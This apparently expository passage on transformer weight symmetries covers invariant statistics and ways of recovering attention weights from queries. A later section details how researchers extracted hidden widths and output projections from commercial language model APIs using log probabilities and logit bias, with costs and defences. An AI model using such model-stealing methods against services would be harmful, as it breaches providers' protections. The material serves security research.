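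DDH is harder to check. A large quantum computer would break it, though that doesn't affect a theorem about ordinary computers. Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and restricted access to the details, so outsiders can't tell whether DDH is affected. If DDH failed, LWE would still support the claim that learning from queries is hard, but for networks with an unspecified constant number of hidden layers instead of six.

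## Transformer weights that can change without changing the function

Most of the symmetries described so far act on one neuron at a time, by moving it, rescaling it or flipping its sign. A language model is a transformer, which alternates feedforward layers with self-attention layers. The neurons in its feedforward layers can still be swapped, but in the attention layers whole matrices can change together.

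### How self-attention works

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector x. Feedforward layers process each token separately, and self-attention layers move information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads, each with four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. For every token, a head computes a query xQ, a key xK and a value xV. The score of one token for another is the dot product of the first token's query with the second token's key. Models divide the scores by the square root of the head's width, a fixed number that the examples below leave out.

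The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive proportions that add up to one, by replacing each score s with eˢ and dividing by the total. The head averages the tokens' values, weighted by these proportions, and multiplies the average by O. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' results.

In one example head, Q has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and K has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have queries (1, 0) and (1, 1), and keys (2, 1) and (0, 1). The first token's scores are 2 for itself and 0 for the second token, which softmax turns into 0.88 and 0.12. The second token's scores are 3 for the first token and 1 for itself, and softmax again gives 0.88 and 0.12, because it depends only on the differences between scores.

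### A matrix between the factors

The score of token x for token y is xQ(yK)ᵀ = xQKᵀyᵀ, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Q and K therefore affect the scores only through the product QKᵀ, which has rows (2, 0) and (3, 1) in the example. Replacing Q with QM and K with K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M of the head's width, leaves this product unchanged because M and its inverse cancel.

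If M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the new Q has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the new K has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The first token's query is now (1, 1), and the two keys are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so that token's scores are still 2 and 0.

Morrow (2026) points out in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that reordering and rescaling the head's coordinates are special cases, in which M is a permutation matrix or a diagonal matrix, respectively. A feedforward layer usually allows little more than these special cases, because its activation function acts on each neuron separately. An attention head applies no activation function between Q and K, so M can mix all the coordinates.

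The value and output matrices, V and O, have the same freedom. Averaging the values and then multiplying by O gives the same result as averaging the tokens and multiplying by VO, so only the product VO matters. Replacing V with VN and O with N⁻¹O, for any invertible matrix N, therefore leaves the function unchanged.

### Reordering and merging heads

The layer adds up its heads' results, so reordering the heads doesn't change its output. Thirty-two heads can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. Each head has to keep its own four matrices, since pairing one head's Q with another's K would change the attention scores.

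Two heads with the same product QKᵀ always produce the same attention proportions, so their value and output matrices affect their combined contribution only through the sum V₁O₁ + V₂O₂. If one head is wide enough to represent this sum, it can produce the whole contribution. The other head's output matrix can then be zero, and its query, key and value matrices can have any entries.

The sum of two heads of width 128 is usually too complex for one head of that width, but it can still be split between the two in new ways. Placing V₁ and V₂ side by side, and O₁ above O₂, turns the pair into a single head of width 256, and any invertible 256 × 256 matrix can mix its values. That gives 65,536 free dimensions, compared with 32,768 for the value and output matrices of two unrelated heads. Like duplicate neurons, heads with exactly equal products would normally exist only because a developer had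 copied them.

### Counting the freedom in one head

Suppose each token vector has 4,096 entries and a head has width 128. Q and K have 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 entries each, or 1,048,576 together. M has 128² = 16,384 entries, so 16,384 dimensions are redundant and the other 1,032,192 affect the product.

If the first 128 rows of Q form an invertible matrix, we can remove the redundancy by choosing M so that those rows become the identity matrix. Their 16,384 entries are then the same for every such head, and the remaining 1,032,192 entries of Q and K determine the product. The product has about 16.8 million entries, but they can't vary independently because its rank is at most 128.

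According to Morrow, the redundant share of the query and key weights is half the head's width divided by the model's width. That share is 1.6% here, but it would be 50% for a single head as wide as the model, so dividing the same number of weights among more heads leaves fewer of them redundant. V and O add another 16,384 redundant dimensions per head, so a layer with 32 such heads has 1,048,576 redundant dimensions among about 67 million weights.

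A typical M changes every entry of Q and K, so the 1.6% is not the share of entries that change.

Inserting M leaves the head's function unchanged, but using one matrix for both queries and keys would restrict the functions that the head can compute. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) considers setting Q equal to K, which would halve the number of query and key weights. The product would then be symmetric, so any two tokens would have the same score for each other, and no token could have a negative score for itself.

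### A bias that softmax removes

Some transformers add biases to the queries, keys and values. Suppose that a model has no rotary position encoding, a method of marking token positions described below, and adds a bias b to every key. The score of a query q for a key k becomes

q · (k + b) = q · k + q · b

The extra term q · b is the same for every key, so it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor. This factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials.

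With b = (5, 2), the first token's scores in the example rise from 2 and 0 to 7 and 5, and the second token's rise from 3 and 1 to 10 and 8. Each pair still differs by 2, so the proportions are still 0.88 and 0.12. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* that omitting the key bias doesn't affect attention, and confirmed this in experiments on language tasks. All 128 entries of each head's key bias can take any value without changing the function, so only someone with the file can find out what they are.

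A query bias does affect the function. Adding (5, 2) to every query instead would raise the first token's scores by 12 and 2, to 14 and 2, because the two keys differ. But the bias may not be identifiable separately from Q. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) notes that if the token vectors contain a constant direction, a model without normalization can recover the bias's contribution from the tokens. Changes to Q can then compensate for changes to the query bias.

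Value biases also affect the output, but only by a constant. The proportions add up to one, so a value bias b always adds bO to the head's result. Morrow observes that the layer's output bias can absorb this constant. Namazifar and colleagues argue that the value bias plays a more prominent role than the query bias. Both can be true, because the total constant can matter a great deal even though the function doesn't determine how it is split between the value biases and the output bias.

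### Proofs that no other symmetries exist

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024 preprint, published 2025) proved that these matrix changes and head reorderings are the only symmetries of a standard attention layer if the layer has no biases or position encoding, its heads are no wider than the token vectors, every QKᵀ and VO has rank equal to the head's width, and no two heads have the same QKᵀ. If two such layers give the same output for every sequence of every length, the first can be turned into the second by reordering its heads and choosing a suitable M and N for each.

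Random initialization satisfies the rank and distinctness conditions with probability one, and both are necessary. Without distinctness, heads with equal products can merge. If the rank is too low, some entries don't affect the function. For example, when a column of K is zero, the corresponding column of Q can have any entries.

The proof depends on a result that plays the role of Sussmann's lemma for tanh. If several heads have different products QKᵀ and their outputs add up to zero for every input, then every VO must be zero. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) later proves a more general version by multiplying out the softmax denominators, which leaves a sum of exponentials with polynomial coefficients, and applying the theory of such sums. If two layers compute the same function, their difference is zero for every input, so each head in the first must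 have a partner in the second with the same QKᵀ and the same VO. Finally, any two ways of writing a matrix as a product of full-rank factors differ only by an invertible matrix between the factors.

The theorem assumes that every token can attend to every other, but most language models use a mask that hides later tokens. The conclusion still holds with the mask, because the last token in a sequence attends to all the others, and without position encoding any token can come last.

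*Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* also proves that generic attention weights, unlike generic ReLU weights, never have hidden symmetries, and derives a formula for the functional dimension. The paper tests the formula on models with equal numbers of weights but different numbers of heads. The number of bits a model could memorize per weight varied with the number of heads, but most of the variation disappeared when the bits were divided by the functional dimension instead.

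Other classifications cover the variants of attention in current language models:

| Work | Attention | Freedom | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, 2024 | Standard, no position encoding | Any invertible M and N for each head | Full rank, different QKᵀ |
| Tran and colleagues, 2026 | Rotary | Any N, but M only rotates and scales within planes | Full rank, different nonzero score products |
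| Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* | Standard and rotary | The same as in the two rows above | Full column rank, "head-wise attention controllability" |
| Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* | Grouped-query, no position encoding | One M and one N for each group of heads | Full rank, different QKᵀ, nearby weights only |

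Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. In a head of width 128, it does this separately in 64 planes. The score then depends on QRₙKᵀ, where n is the distance between the two tokens and Rₙ is the combined rotation. M cancels only if it commutes with these rotations, so it can only rotate and scale within each plane. That leaves two free dimensions per plane, or 128 in total instead of 16,384. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026), the companion paper, gives the same reduction. The freedom in V and O doesn't change, but the key bias now matters because its contribution to a score depends on the key's position.

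In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so the heads in a group must use the same M and the same N. If 32 query heads form eight groups, the layer has a quarter as many redundant dimensions as it would if each query head had its own key and value matrices.

Wang and Wang extend their result from single layers to whole models. They count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million weights. This matches the usual design for that size, since 12 layers of 12 heads with width 64 give 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648. They also tested GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. Changes allowed by their theorem preserved the outputs to machine precision, while changes it rules out caused large errors. The tests confirm that the listed symmetries preserve the outputs, but trying some of the forbidden changes can't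 show that there are no other symmetries.

Wang and Wang's claim about whole models seems too strong. They describe the full set of symmetries as a combination of separate symmetries for each layer, and they include models such as LLaMA. But those models also have a symmetry that involves every layer at once, described below. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no complete classification across the layers of a deep model, and Shahverdi and colleagues call the identifiability of deep softmax attention an open problem.

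### Normalization and gated layers

Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides each token vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. This happens outside the products QKᵀ and VO, so it doesn't restrict M or N. Multiplying a gain by a nonzero constant leaves the function unchanged if the corresponding row of every matrix that reads the result is divided by the same constant. Once the gains are multiplied into those matrices, rotating the token vectors throughout the model also leaves the function unchanged, provided every matrix that reads or writes the vectors is rotated to match. Without normalization, any invertible matrix could take the place of the rotation. RMSNorm rules out most of these matrices but allows rotations because they preserve each vector's length.

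Gated feedforward layers such as SwiGLU give each neuron two sets of incoming weights, each producing a weighted sum of the inputs. The neuron applies an activation function to the first sum, the gate, and multiplies the result by the second. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that multiplying the second set of weights by a factor and dividing the outgoing weights by it preserves the function, but the gate has to stay fixed. Mixing neurons would change the function, according to *GaugeQuant* (2026), because the activation and the multiplication both act on each neuron separately.

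*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) confirms that opposite rescalings of Q and K, and of V and O, still cancel in a block with RMSNorm, rotary encoding, grouped queries and SwiGLU.

### Statistics that survive mixing

Reordering and rescaling neurons don't change a ReLU network's sum of absolute path products. One can compute the same sum for paths that enter a head through Q and leave through K, but it isn't an invariant statistic for attention. These are the results for the example head before and after inserting M:

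| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First token's scores | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Sum of squares of Q and K | 9 | 11 |
| Sum of absolute path products | 6 | 10 |
| Sum of squares of QKᵀ | 14 | 14 |
| Singular values of QKᵀ | 3.70, 0.54 | 3.70, 0.54 |

M changes the value in the third row because it adds a multiple of one of the head's two coordinates to the other. Reordering or rescaling the coordinates would leave the value at 6. If M instead has rows (1, 1000) and (0, 1), the sum becomes 7,998. An investigator who finds an unusually large value cannot tell whether it came from training or from a harmless change of coordinates. The singular values in the last row measure how strongly QKᵀ stretches vectors in different directions.

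Independently trained heads differ by such mixing. Tran and colleagues tested this in 2026 on small vision and text models with six layers of four heads. They retrained the first attention layer from different random starts, then measured how far the loss rose along a straight line between the weights of two resulting models. Reordering the heads to match left roughly 60–90% of the rise. When they also rotated the coordinates inside each head to align them, 10–16% of the original rise remained. Their full method, which allows more general changes, left 7–12%.

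Common measurements of a transformer can change after a simple rescaling that leaves its function the same. Kim multiplied the query matrices of trained models by various factors and divided the key matrices by the same factors, which left the predictions unchanged. He then ranked the attention heads by the size of their gradients, as some developers do to decide which ones to remove. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the top three heads before and after rescaling had a median of one head in common. In one case, removing heads according to the two rankings gave models with accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%.

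Even if a developer is cooperative, an investigator may receive matrices that differ from the ones training produced, because compression can change a model's coordinates. Kim points out that some compression methods rescale matrices before storing them at lower precision, while another rotates the model's internal vectors before deleting rows and columns. *GaugeQuant* learns rotations between V and O to prepare a model for storage at lower precision.

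The remedy is to measure the effective parameters, the combinations of weights on which the layer's function depends:

- Without rotary encoding, these are QKᵀ and VO for each head. If the layer has biases, they also include the query bias multiplied by Kᵀ, and the total constant that the value and output biases add.
- With rotary encoding, QRₙKᵀ for every distance n replaces QKᵀ. The product QKᵀ alone is still invariant, but it covers only the distance zero.
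- In a gated feedforward layer, they are each neuron's gate weights, along with the products of its other incoming weights and its outgoing weights.

Heads and neurons can still change places, so a statistic must also not depend on their order, or the investigator must first match them. Tran and colleagues match heads by comparing their products, which doesn't require knowing M or N. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes formulating the transformer itself in terms of invariant quantities.

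An investigator can compute these statistics without building a matrix with 16.8 million entries for each head, because the squares of the singular values of QKᵀ are the eigenvalues of QᵀQKᵀK, which is only 128 × 128. Rotating all the token vectors in an RMSNorm model changes the entries of QKᵀ but not its singular values, as long as the investigator multiplies the gains into Q and K first. The singular values are therefore safer than the entries for comparing whole models.

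## How far a transformer's function fixes its effective parameters

If queries could reveal all of a model's effective parameters, an investigator would gain nothing by computing them from the file. Queries can recover the effective parameters of a single attention layer that accepts any vectors as tokens. Uniqueness theorems for deep stacks of attention layers cover only simplified models. An attack on commercial language models recovered only the last layer.

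### Recovering one head

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover a single softmax head whose output is one number. The last token, q, attends to all the tokens. Its score for a token x is qWxᵀ, where W = QKᵀ. The output is the average of the tokens' values, x·v, weighted by the softmax of the scores. The vector v combines V, O and the weights that reduce the head's result to one number.

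If the sequence has only one token, its proportion is 1 whatever its score, so the output is x·v. Querying each coordinate vector on its own therefore gives the entries of v.

To find W, the attacker submits two tokens, q + u followed by q. Their scores differ by qWuᵀ, and with two tokens the softmax function reduces to the logistic function σ of this difference. The output is

q·v + σ(qWuᵀ) × (u·v)

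The attacker already knows v, so can solve for σ(qWuᵀ) and invert σ to get qWuᵀ. If q and u are coordinate vectors, this is a single entry of W. Here are the queries for the earlier example head, whose W has rows (2, 0) and (3, 1), with v = (4, 2):

| Sequence | Output | Proportion on the first token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | First entry of v is 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | Second entry of v is 2 |
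| (2, 0), (1, 0) | 7.52 | 0.88 | First row of W starts with 2 |
| (1, 1), (1, 0) | 5 | 0.5 | First row ends with 0 |
| (1, 1), (0, 1) | 5.81 | 0.95 | Second row starts with 3 |
| (0, 2), (0, 1) | 3.46 | 0.73 | Second row ends with 1 |

In the third row, for example, (7.52 − 4)/4 = 0.88, which is σ(2).

For tokens of width d, the method takes d + d² queries. If some entry of v is zero, the attacker combines that coordinate with another one in u. If every entry of v is zero, the output is always zero and W could be anything.

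At width 4,096, d² is about 16.8 million. But for a head of width 128, W has rank at most 128, and Bhattamishra and colleagues use this to reduce the number of queries to a constant multiple of about 520,000 (128 × 4,096).

When two scores differ by 20, the proportion differs from 1 by only 0.000000002, so a tiny error in the output can cause a large error in the inversion. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore scale the tokens down until every score difference lies between −½ and ½. If the attacker has suitable bounds on the weights, the error in W is then at most proportional to the error in the outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues can also estimate W from only whether the output is positive, by rescaling the tokens until the answer changes.

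The method also works when the head feeds a ReLU layer without biases. Negating every token leaves the scores unchanged, because each score multiplies two tokens, but reverses the sign of the head's result z. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the output for the negated sequence from the original output removes the effect of the ReLU.

### Separating several heads

A layer with several heads returns only the sum of their contributions. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) first treat heads with the same W as one head, since no query can distinguish them. They then separate the heads by repeating a token.

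Suppose the sequence is q + u followed by m copies of q. For head h, let rₕ be the exponential of qWₕuᵀ and let cₕ = u·vₕ. In the softmax, the first token's exponential is rₕ times that of each copy of q, so its proportion is rₕ/(m + rₕ). Subtracting the output for q alone leaves

R(m) = c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + c₂r₂/(m + r₂) + ⋯

with one term for each head. This is a rational function of m, which means one polynomial divided by another. For H heads it has 2H unknown coefficients, so 2H values of m determine it.

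For example, suppose a layer with two heads gives R(1) = 1.2, R(2) = 0.833, R(3) = 0.629 and R(4) = 0.5. The only function of the right form with these values is

(2m + 16)/(m² + 6m + 8) = 6/(m + 2) − 4/(m + 4)

The denominators give r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 4, so qWₕuᵀ is 0.69 for the first head and 1.39 for the second. Dividing 6 by 2 and −4 by 4 gives c₁ = 3 and c₂ = −1. As with tanh networks, we can read the weights from the poles. A prompt cannot contain −2 copies of a token, but four outputs from ordinary prompts determine the function there too.

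Each choice of u and q gives such a pair of numbers for every head but doesn't show which pair belongs to which head. Kim and Kim match the pairs from different choices by adding vectors. Suppose the heads' scores are 1 and 5 for u₁, and 2 and 3 for u₂. Because scores add, the scores for u₁ + u₂ must be either 3 and 8 or 4 and 7. If a query gives 3 and 8, the head with score 1 for u₁ has score 2 for u₂.

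Recovering every Wₕ and vₕ requires 2d² − 1 choices of u and q, with 2H sequences for each choice, plus one single-token sequence. That makes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about 2.1 billion for 32 heads at width 4,096.

Kim and Kim also prove that one output number at the last token, known for every sequence of three tokens, is enough to determine the heads. This is less information than in the earlier theorem of Tran and colleagues, which compared complete outputs for sequences of every length.

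The recovery method needs very precise outputs. With 180-digit outputs, Kim and Kim recovered every head in all their tests. They also tried rounding the outputs to 64-bit numbers while keeping the later calculations at high precision. At width 3, they recovered all the heads to within 0.01 in 99 of 100 layers with two heads, one of 100 with four heads and none of 100 with eight. The function determines the heads in every case, but 64-bit outputs usually aren't precise enough to recover them.

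Under further conditions, Kim and Kim can also rebuild a whole one-layer transformer with a ReLU feedforward layer. If the original has n neurons, the copy can have up to 2n + 2 neurons, so it reproduces the original's function but not necessarily its feedforward weights.

### Uniqueness in deep stacks

In a stack of single-head attention layers without skip connections, multiplying one layer's output by any invertible matrix leaves the function unchanged if the next layer's matrices undo the multiplication. The function therefore no longer determines W and VO for each layer.

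Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, used combinations of matrices that these changes don't affect. Write Vᵢ for the product VO of layer i, and Pᵢ for V₁V₂⋯Vᵢ, where P₀ is the identity matrix. The effective parameters of a stack with D layers are then

Mᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁WᵢPᵢ₋₁ᵀ for each layer, and L = V₁V₂⋯V_D

Mᵢ expresses layer i's scores in the coordinates of the original input tokens, and L combines all the value matrices.

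Henry and colleagues conjectured that for generic weights, the function of such a stack determines L and every Mᵢ exactly. They proved this for one layer. For two layers, they computed the rank of the matrix of derivatives at widths from 3 to 10. The rank matched the conjecture every time, but it is evidence only about nearby weights.

They also studied "lightning" attention, which uses the raw scores instead of softmax proportions. Doubling W and halving V therefore leaves its function unchanged. Softmax removes this freedom because doubling the scores changes the proportions. For generic weights and at least three tokens, they proved that the function of a deep lightning stack determines L and the Mᵢ up to such rescalings.

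*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proved the conjecture for softmax and for other real-analytic functions that could replace the exponential. The proof recovers L first. If all the input tokens equal the same vector m, averaging them has no effect in any layer, so the output is mL.

To recover the scores, Konda uses tokens that are almost equal. Take the two tokens m + εz and m − εz, where ε is small. Their mean is m, and their contrast (half the difference between them) is εz. If we leave the value matrices aside, one softmax layer changes these to

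mean: m + ε²(mMzᵀ)z + smaller terms

contrast: ε³(zMzᵀ)z + smaller terms

For example, let the tokens be the numbers 1.1 and 0.9, with M = 1. The layer turns them into 1.01096 and 1.00898. The mean moves by about 0.01, or ε², and the contrast falls from 0.1 to about 0.001, or ε³.

The next layer therefore receives a contrast of order ε³ and moves the mean by an amount of order ε⁶. The third layer moves it by order ε¹⁸. Konda reads M₁ from the ε² term, subtracts the first layer's exact effect, reads M₂ from the ε⁶ term, and so on. If M = 1 in three layers of the example, the layers move the mean by about 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸. Near 1, 64-bit floating-point numbers are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the third layer's effect would be lost in rounding.

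The theorem requires that L is not zero and that no Mᵢ is zero or antisymmetric (equal to minus its own transpose), except that for softmax the last layer's M can be anything. An investigator can check these conditions from the file. If they hold, all weights in the same architecture that give the same function, including non-generic ones, have the same effective parameters.

### Layers that erase later scores

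If M = 0 in some layer, all its scores are zero and every token becomes the mean of the tokens. Later layers then average identical tokens, so their scores could take any values without changing the function.

With only two tokens, an antisymmetric M also makes the tokens equal. Let M have rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and let the tokens be (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each token's attention weights are 0.88 on (1, 1) and 0.12 on (1, −1), so both tokens become (1, 0.76). This shared value still depends on M, so the function determines this layer's scores but not those of later layers.

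When three or more tokens don't lie on one line, a nonzero antisymmetric M can preserve some of the differences between them. Konda shows that in a two-layer softmax stack with at least three tokens and nonzero L, the second layer's scores are free only if M₁ = 0. The question remains open for deeper stacks in which some layers violate the theorem's conditions.

Scores that don't affect the function could preserve traces of the initialization, just as the weights from a pixel that is always zero can. If a layer's query and key matrices are all zero, gradient descent without weight decay leaves them at zero and never changes the query and key matrices of later layers.

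### Directions too faint to measure

A trained layer is unlikely to make all tokens exactly equal, but it could come close. To study this, Konda multiplied every query and key matrix by a small number t and measured how much small changes to the weights could alter the outputs.

One test used three layers of width 4, with heads of width 2 and value matrices equal to the identity. This network has 96 weights, and so 96 independent directions of change:

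| Directions | What they change | Effect on the outputs when t is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Nothing that affects the function | Stays exactly zero |
| 16 | L | Stays about the same |
| 12 | M₁ | Falls to about 1/2 |
| 12 | M₂ | Falls to about 1/32 |
| 12 | M₃ | Falls to about 1/131,072 |

Of the 44 directions with no effect, 12 mix the coordinates inside the heads and 32 change coordinates between layers.

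The last row follows from how contrast shrinks. Because M contains both Q and K, it is proportional to t². Each layer cubes the incoming contrast and multiplies it by M, so the contrast is proportional to t² when it reaches the second layer and t⁸ when it reaches the third. The third layer's effect on the mean is proportional to the square of that contrast, t¹⁶. Changing Q changes M in proportion to K, which adds one more factor of t and gives t¹⁷.

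At t = 0.06, the weakest nonzero effect was about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. A rank calculation that ignores effects below 10⁻¹⁰ of the largest gives 40 instead of the true 52, and computing with 120 digits doesn't help unless the cutoff is lowered too. Anyone relying on this calculation would wrongly conclude that the function leaves the third layer's 12 directions undetermined. The theory gives the correct number of undetermined directions, 44, in advance.

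Recovering even a single number can be difficult. Konda took a two-layer network in which every weight was known except one number, used for both the query and the key in the last layer. The typical error in the recovered number was 0.5% when the noise in the output was about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 131% when the noise was a thousand times as large.

These networks had chosen or random weights, and Konda left it to future work to find out how often trained networks have such faint directions. The effect may be much weaker in practical transformers, because their skip connections help preserve the differences between tokens.

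### What the theorems leave out

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. If the tokens have a contrast of order ε, skip connections normally keep it at that order from layer to layer. Every layer then moves the mean by an amount of order ε², so Konda's proof can no longer separate the layers' effects. The effective parameters may still be unique. Henry and colleagues expect them to be unique for lightning attention with skip connections, and Dahlgren and colleagues' theorem on polynomial residual networks shows that skip connections can even remove symmetries. Shahverdi and colleagues leave skip connections out of their theory.

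RMSNorm would also interfere with the proof, because identical tokens would no longer pass through the layers with only the value matrices acting on them.

A causal mask, which hides later tokens, changes which layers can erase information. Suppose M = 0 and the tokens are 1 and 3. Without a mask, both become 2. With a mask, the first token attends only to itself and stays 1, while the second becomes 2. Because the tokens still differ, attention scores in later layers can affect the function.

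Konda leaves skip connections and masks to future work, along with deep stacks that have several heads per layer.

Both the theorems on deep stacks and the query methods also assume that tokens can be arbitrary vectors. A language model accepts only tokens from its vocabulary, each with its own fixed vector. GPT-4's vocabulary, for instance, has about 100,000 tokens.

Some steps of the query methods would still work under this restriction. In a single layer without position encoding, an attacker could still repeat a vocabulary token, so Kim and Kim's rational function would separate the heads for a given pair of tokens. But to match the heads found for one pair with those found for another, the attacker needs a token whose vector is the sum of others, which a vocabulary is unlikely to contain. Konda's proof requires tokens that are arbitrarily close together, but the distances between tokens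 in a vocabulary are fixed.

### The last layer of a language model

A language model's last layer is easier to study than the earlier ones because it is linear. It multiplies the final token vector by a matrix called the output projection, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used a model's output scores to find its hidden width, the number of entries in the final token vector. Suppose the width is 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the output projection are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third score is then always the sum of the first two. If each prompt's three scores are treated as a point, all the points lie on one plane, so the scores for any third prompt are a combination of those for two others.

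In general, the score vectors of a model of width h all lie in an h-dimensional space. To estimate h, the attacker sends slightly more than h random prompts, arranges the scores in a matrix and computes its rank. Rounding errors keep the singular values after the first h from being exactly zero, so the attacker looks for the point where the singular values drop sharply.

This attack found the width to within one dimension for five of six open models, including LLaMA models of width 4,096 and 8,192. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues traced the difference to the model's final token vectors, which effectively use only 757 dimensions, so seeing that the width is 768 requires the model's file.

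The same matrix of scores also gives the output projection, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that this is the only ambiguity when two models of the same width give the same scores, provided that the final token vectors span the h-dimensional space and both output projections have rank h. The theorem applies to ordinary prompts because it doesn't need arbitrary vectors as inputs. If only the probabilities are known, adding the same vector to every row of the output projection is also undetectable, because softmax cancels the shift.

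For a LLaMA model with width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the output projection has about 131 million entries, and the unknown matrix leaves about 16.8 million degrees of freedom. Carlini and colleagues show that the transformer's structure restricts this matrix to rotations and reflections, which would leave about 8.4 million. But their efficient algorithm recovers the projection only up to a general matrix.

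Rounding the weights could in principle remove the remaining freedom to change coordinates. Developers often store large models with only 4 or 8 bits per weight, and most changes of coordinates would turn the stored values into numbers that the format can't represent. Finding the right coordinates is NP-hard in general, though it may be easier for particular models.

### What the interface allows

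Commercial services don't usually return all the scores. When Carlini and colleagues began their work, OpenAI's interface gave the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, which was enough to recover the other scores.

Suppose the likeliest token has a score of 12 and another token has a score of 3. Adding a bias of 20 to the second token raises its score to 23, which brings it into the top five. The two log probabilities now differ by 23 − 12 = 11. Subtracting the bias gives −9, the difference between the original scores. With five visible tokens, each query gives the scores of four tokens relative to the originally likeliest one.

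Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

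OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For ada and babbage, the researchers recovered the output projection with a typical error of less than 0.001 per entry, after aligning it with the original using the best h × h matrix.

By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log probabilities does not stop the attack if users can still add biases, because an attacker can search for the bias at which each token becomes the most likely. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when log probabilities were available. Carlini and colleagues also warn that other settings, such as those controlling how randomly the model picks its next token, could reveal the scores.

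A developer can also disguise the width by adding columns to the output projection and feeding them random noise. In one demonstration, the noise raised the calculated rank enough to make GPT-2 Small appear to have width 1,024, but was too weak to noticeably affect the model's predictions.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn how a provider fine-tunes its models by checking whether the output projection, the last layer, changes. If fine-tuning left it unchanged, the original and fine-tuned models would produce score vectors in the same h-dimensional space, which an attacker could test with queries alone.

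The output projection contains only a small share of a model's weights, about 2% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those layers are nonlinear. Attacks that recover ReLU networks don't work on these models because they require tiny input changes, which an attacker limited to vocabulary tokens can't make.

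## What invariant statistics can add to behaviour

Queries recover only a small part of a large language model, but an investigator who has the weights can compute any invariant statistic directly. Such a statistic can add to what the investigator learns from behaviour, because investigators never know the function exactly and some trained weights are not identifiable. It would add nothing if the weights were identifiable and the investigator knew the function exactly.

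### Zero conditional information

If a model's fibre is one orbit and the symmetries don't change a statistic T, then every weight setting that computes the model's function gives the same value of T. Anyone who knew the function exactly could therefore work out T without the weights file. This is why knowing the function that the earlier network f computes is enough to find its sum of absolute path products, 33.

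Information theory gives a precise way to say what this means for training history. Let H be the training history and F the exact function. The investigator is uncertain about H, T and F, so we treat all three as random. The conditional mutual information I(H; T | F) is the average number of bits that T provides about H to someone who already knows F:

I(H; T | F) = average of log₂ [ p(H, T | F) / (p(H | F) · p(T | F)) ]

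Here p(H | F) is the probability of the history given the function, and p(H, T | F) is the probability of the history and the statistic together. If the function determines T, then p(T | F) is 1 and p(H, T | F) equals p(H | F). The fraction is therefore always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so

I(H; T | F) = 0

The average covers every model the investigator might meet, so all of them, except a set with probability zero, need identifiable weights. The investigator also needs to know each model's architecture, because a fibre contains only weight settings of one architecture. For a single model, it is enough that its own fibre is one orbit.

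T can still be good evidence about training. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained a product of two matrices, UVᵀ, to match measurements of a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3. Adam, a widely used optimizer that scales each weight's step separately, found solutions of higher rank than gradient descent did. The rank of UVᵀ is therefore evidence about the optimizer. But UVᵀ is the function this model computes, so someone who knows the function can calculate the rank without the file.

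### Which symmetries count

Konda points out that one can infer a property of the weights from the function only if the property is the same throughout each fibre, the set of all weights that compute a given function. If "invariant" means unaffected by any change of the weights that preserves the function, all invariant statistics meet this condition by definition. They then add no information once the function is known, for any network, and no identifiability theorem is needed to show this.

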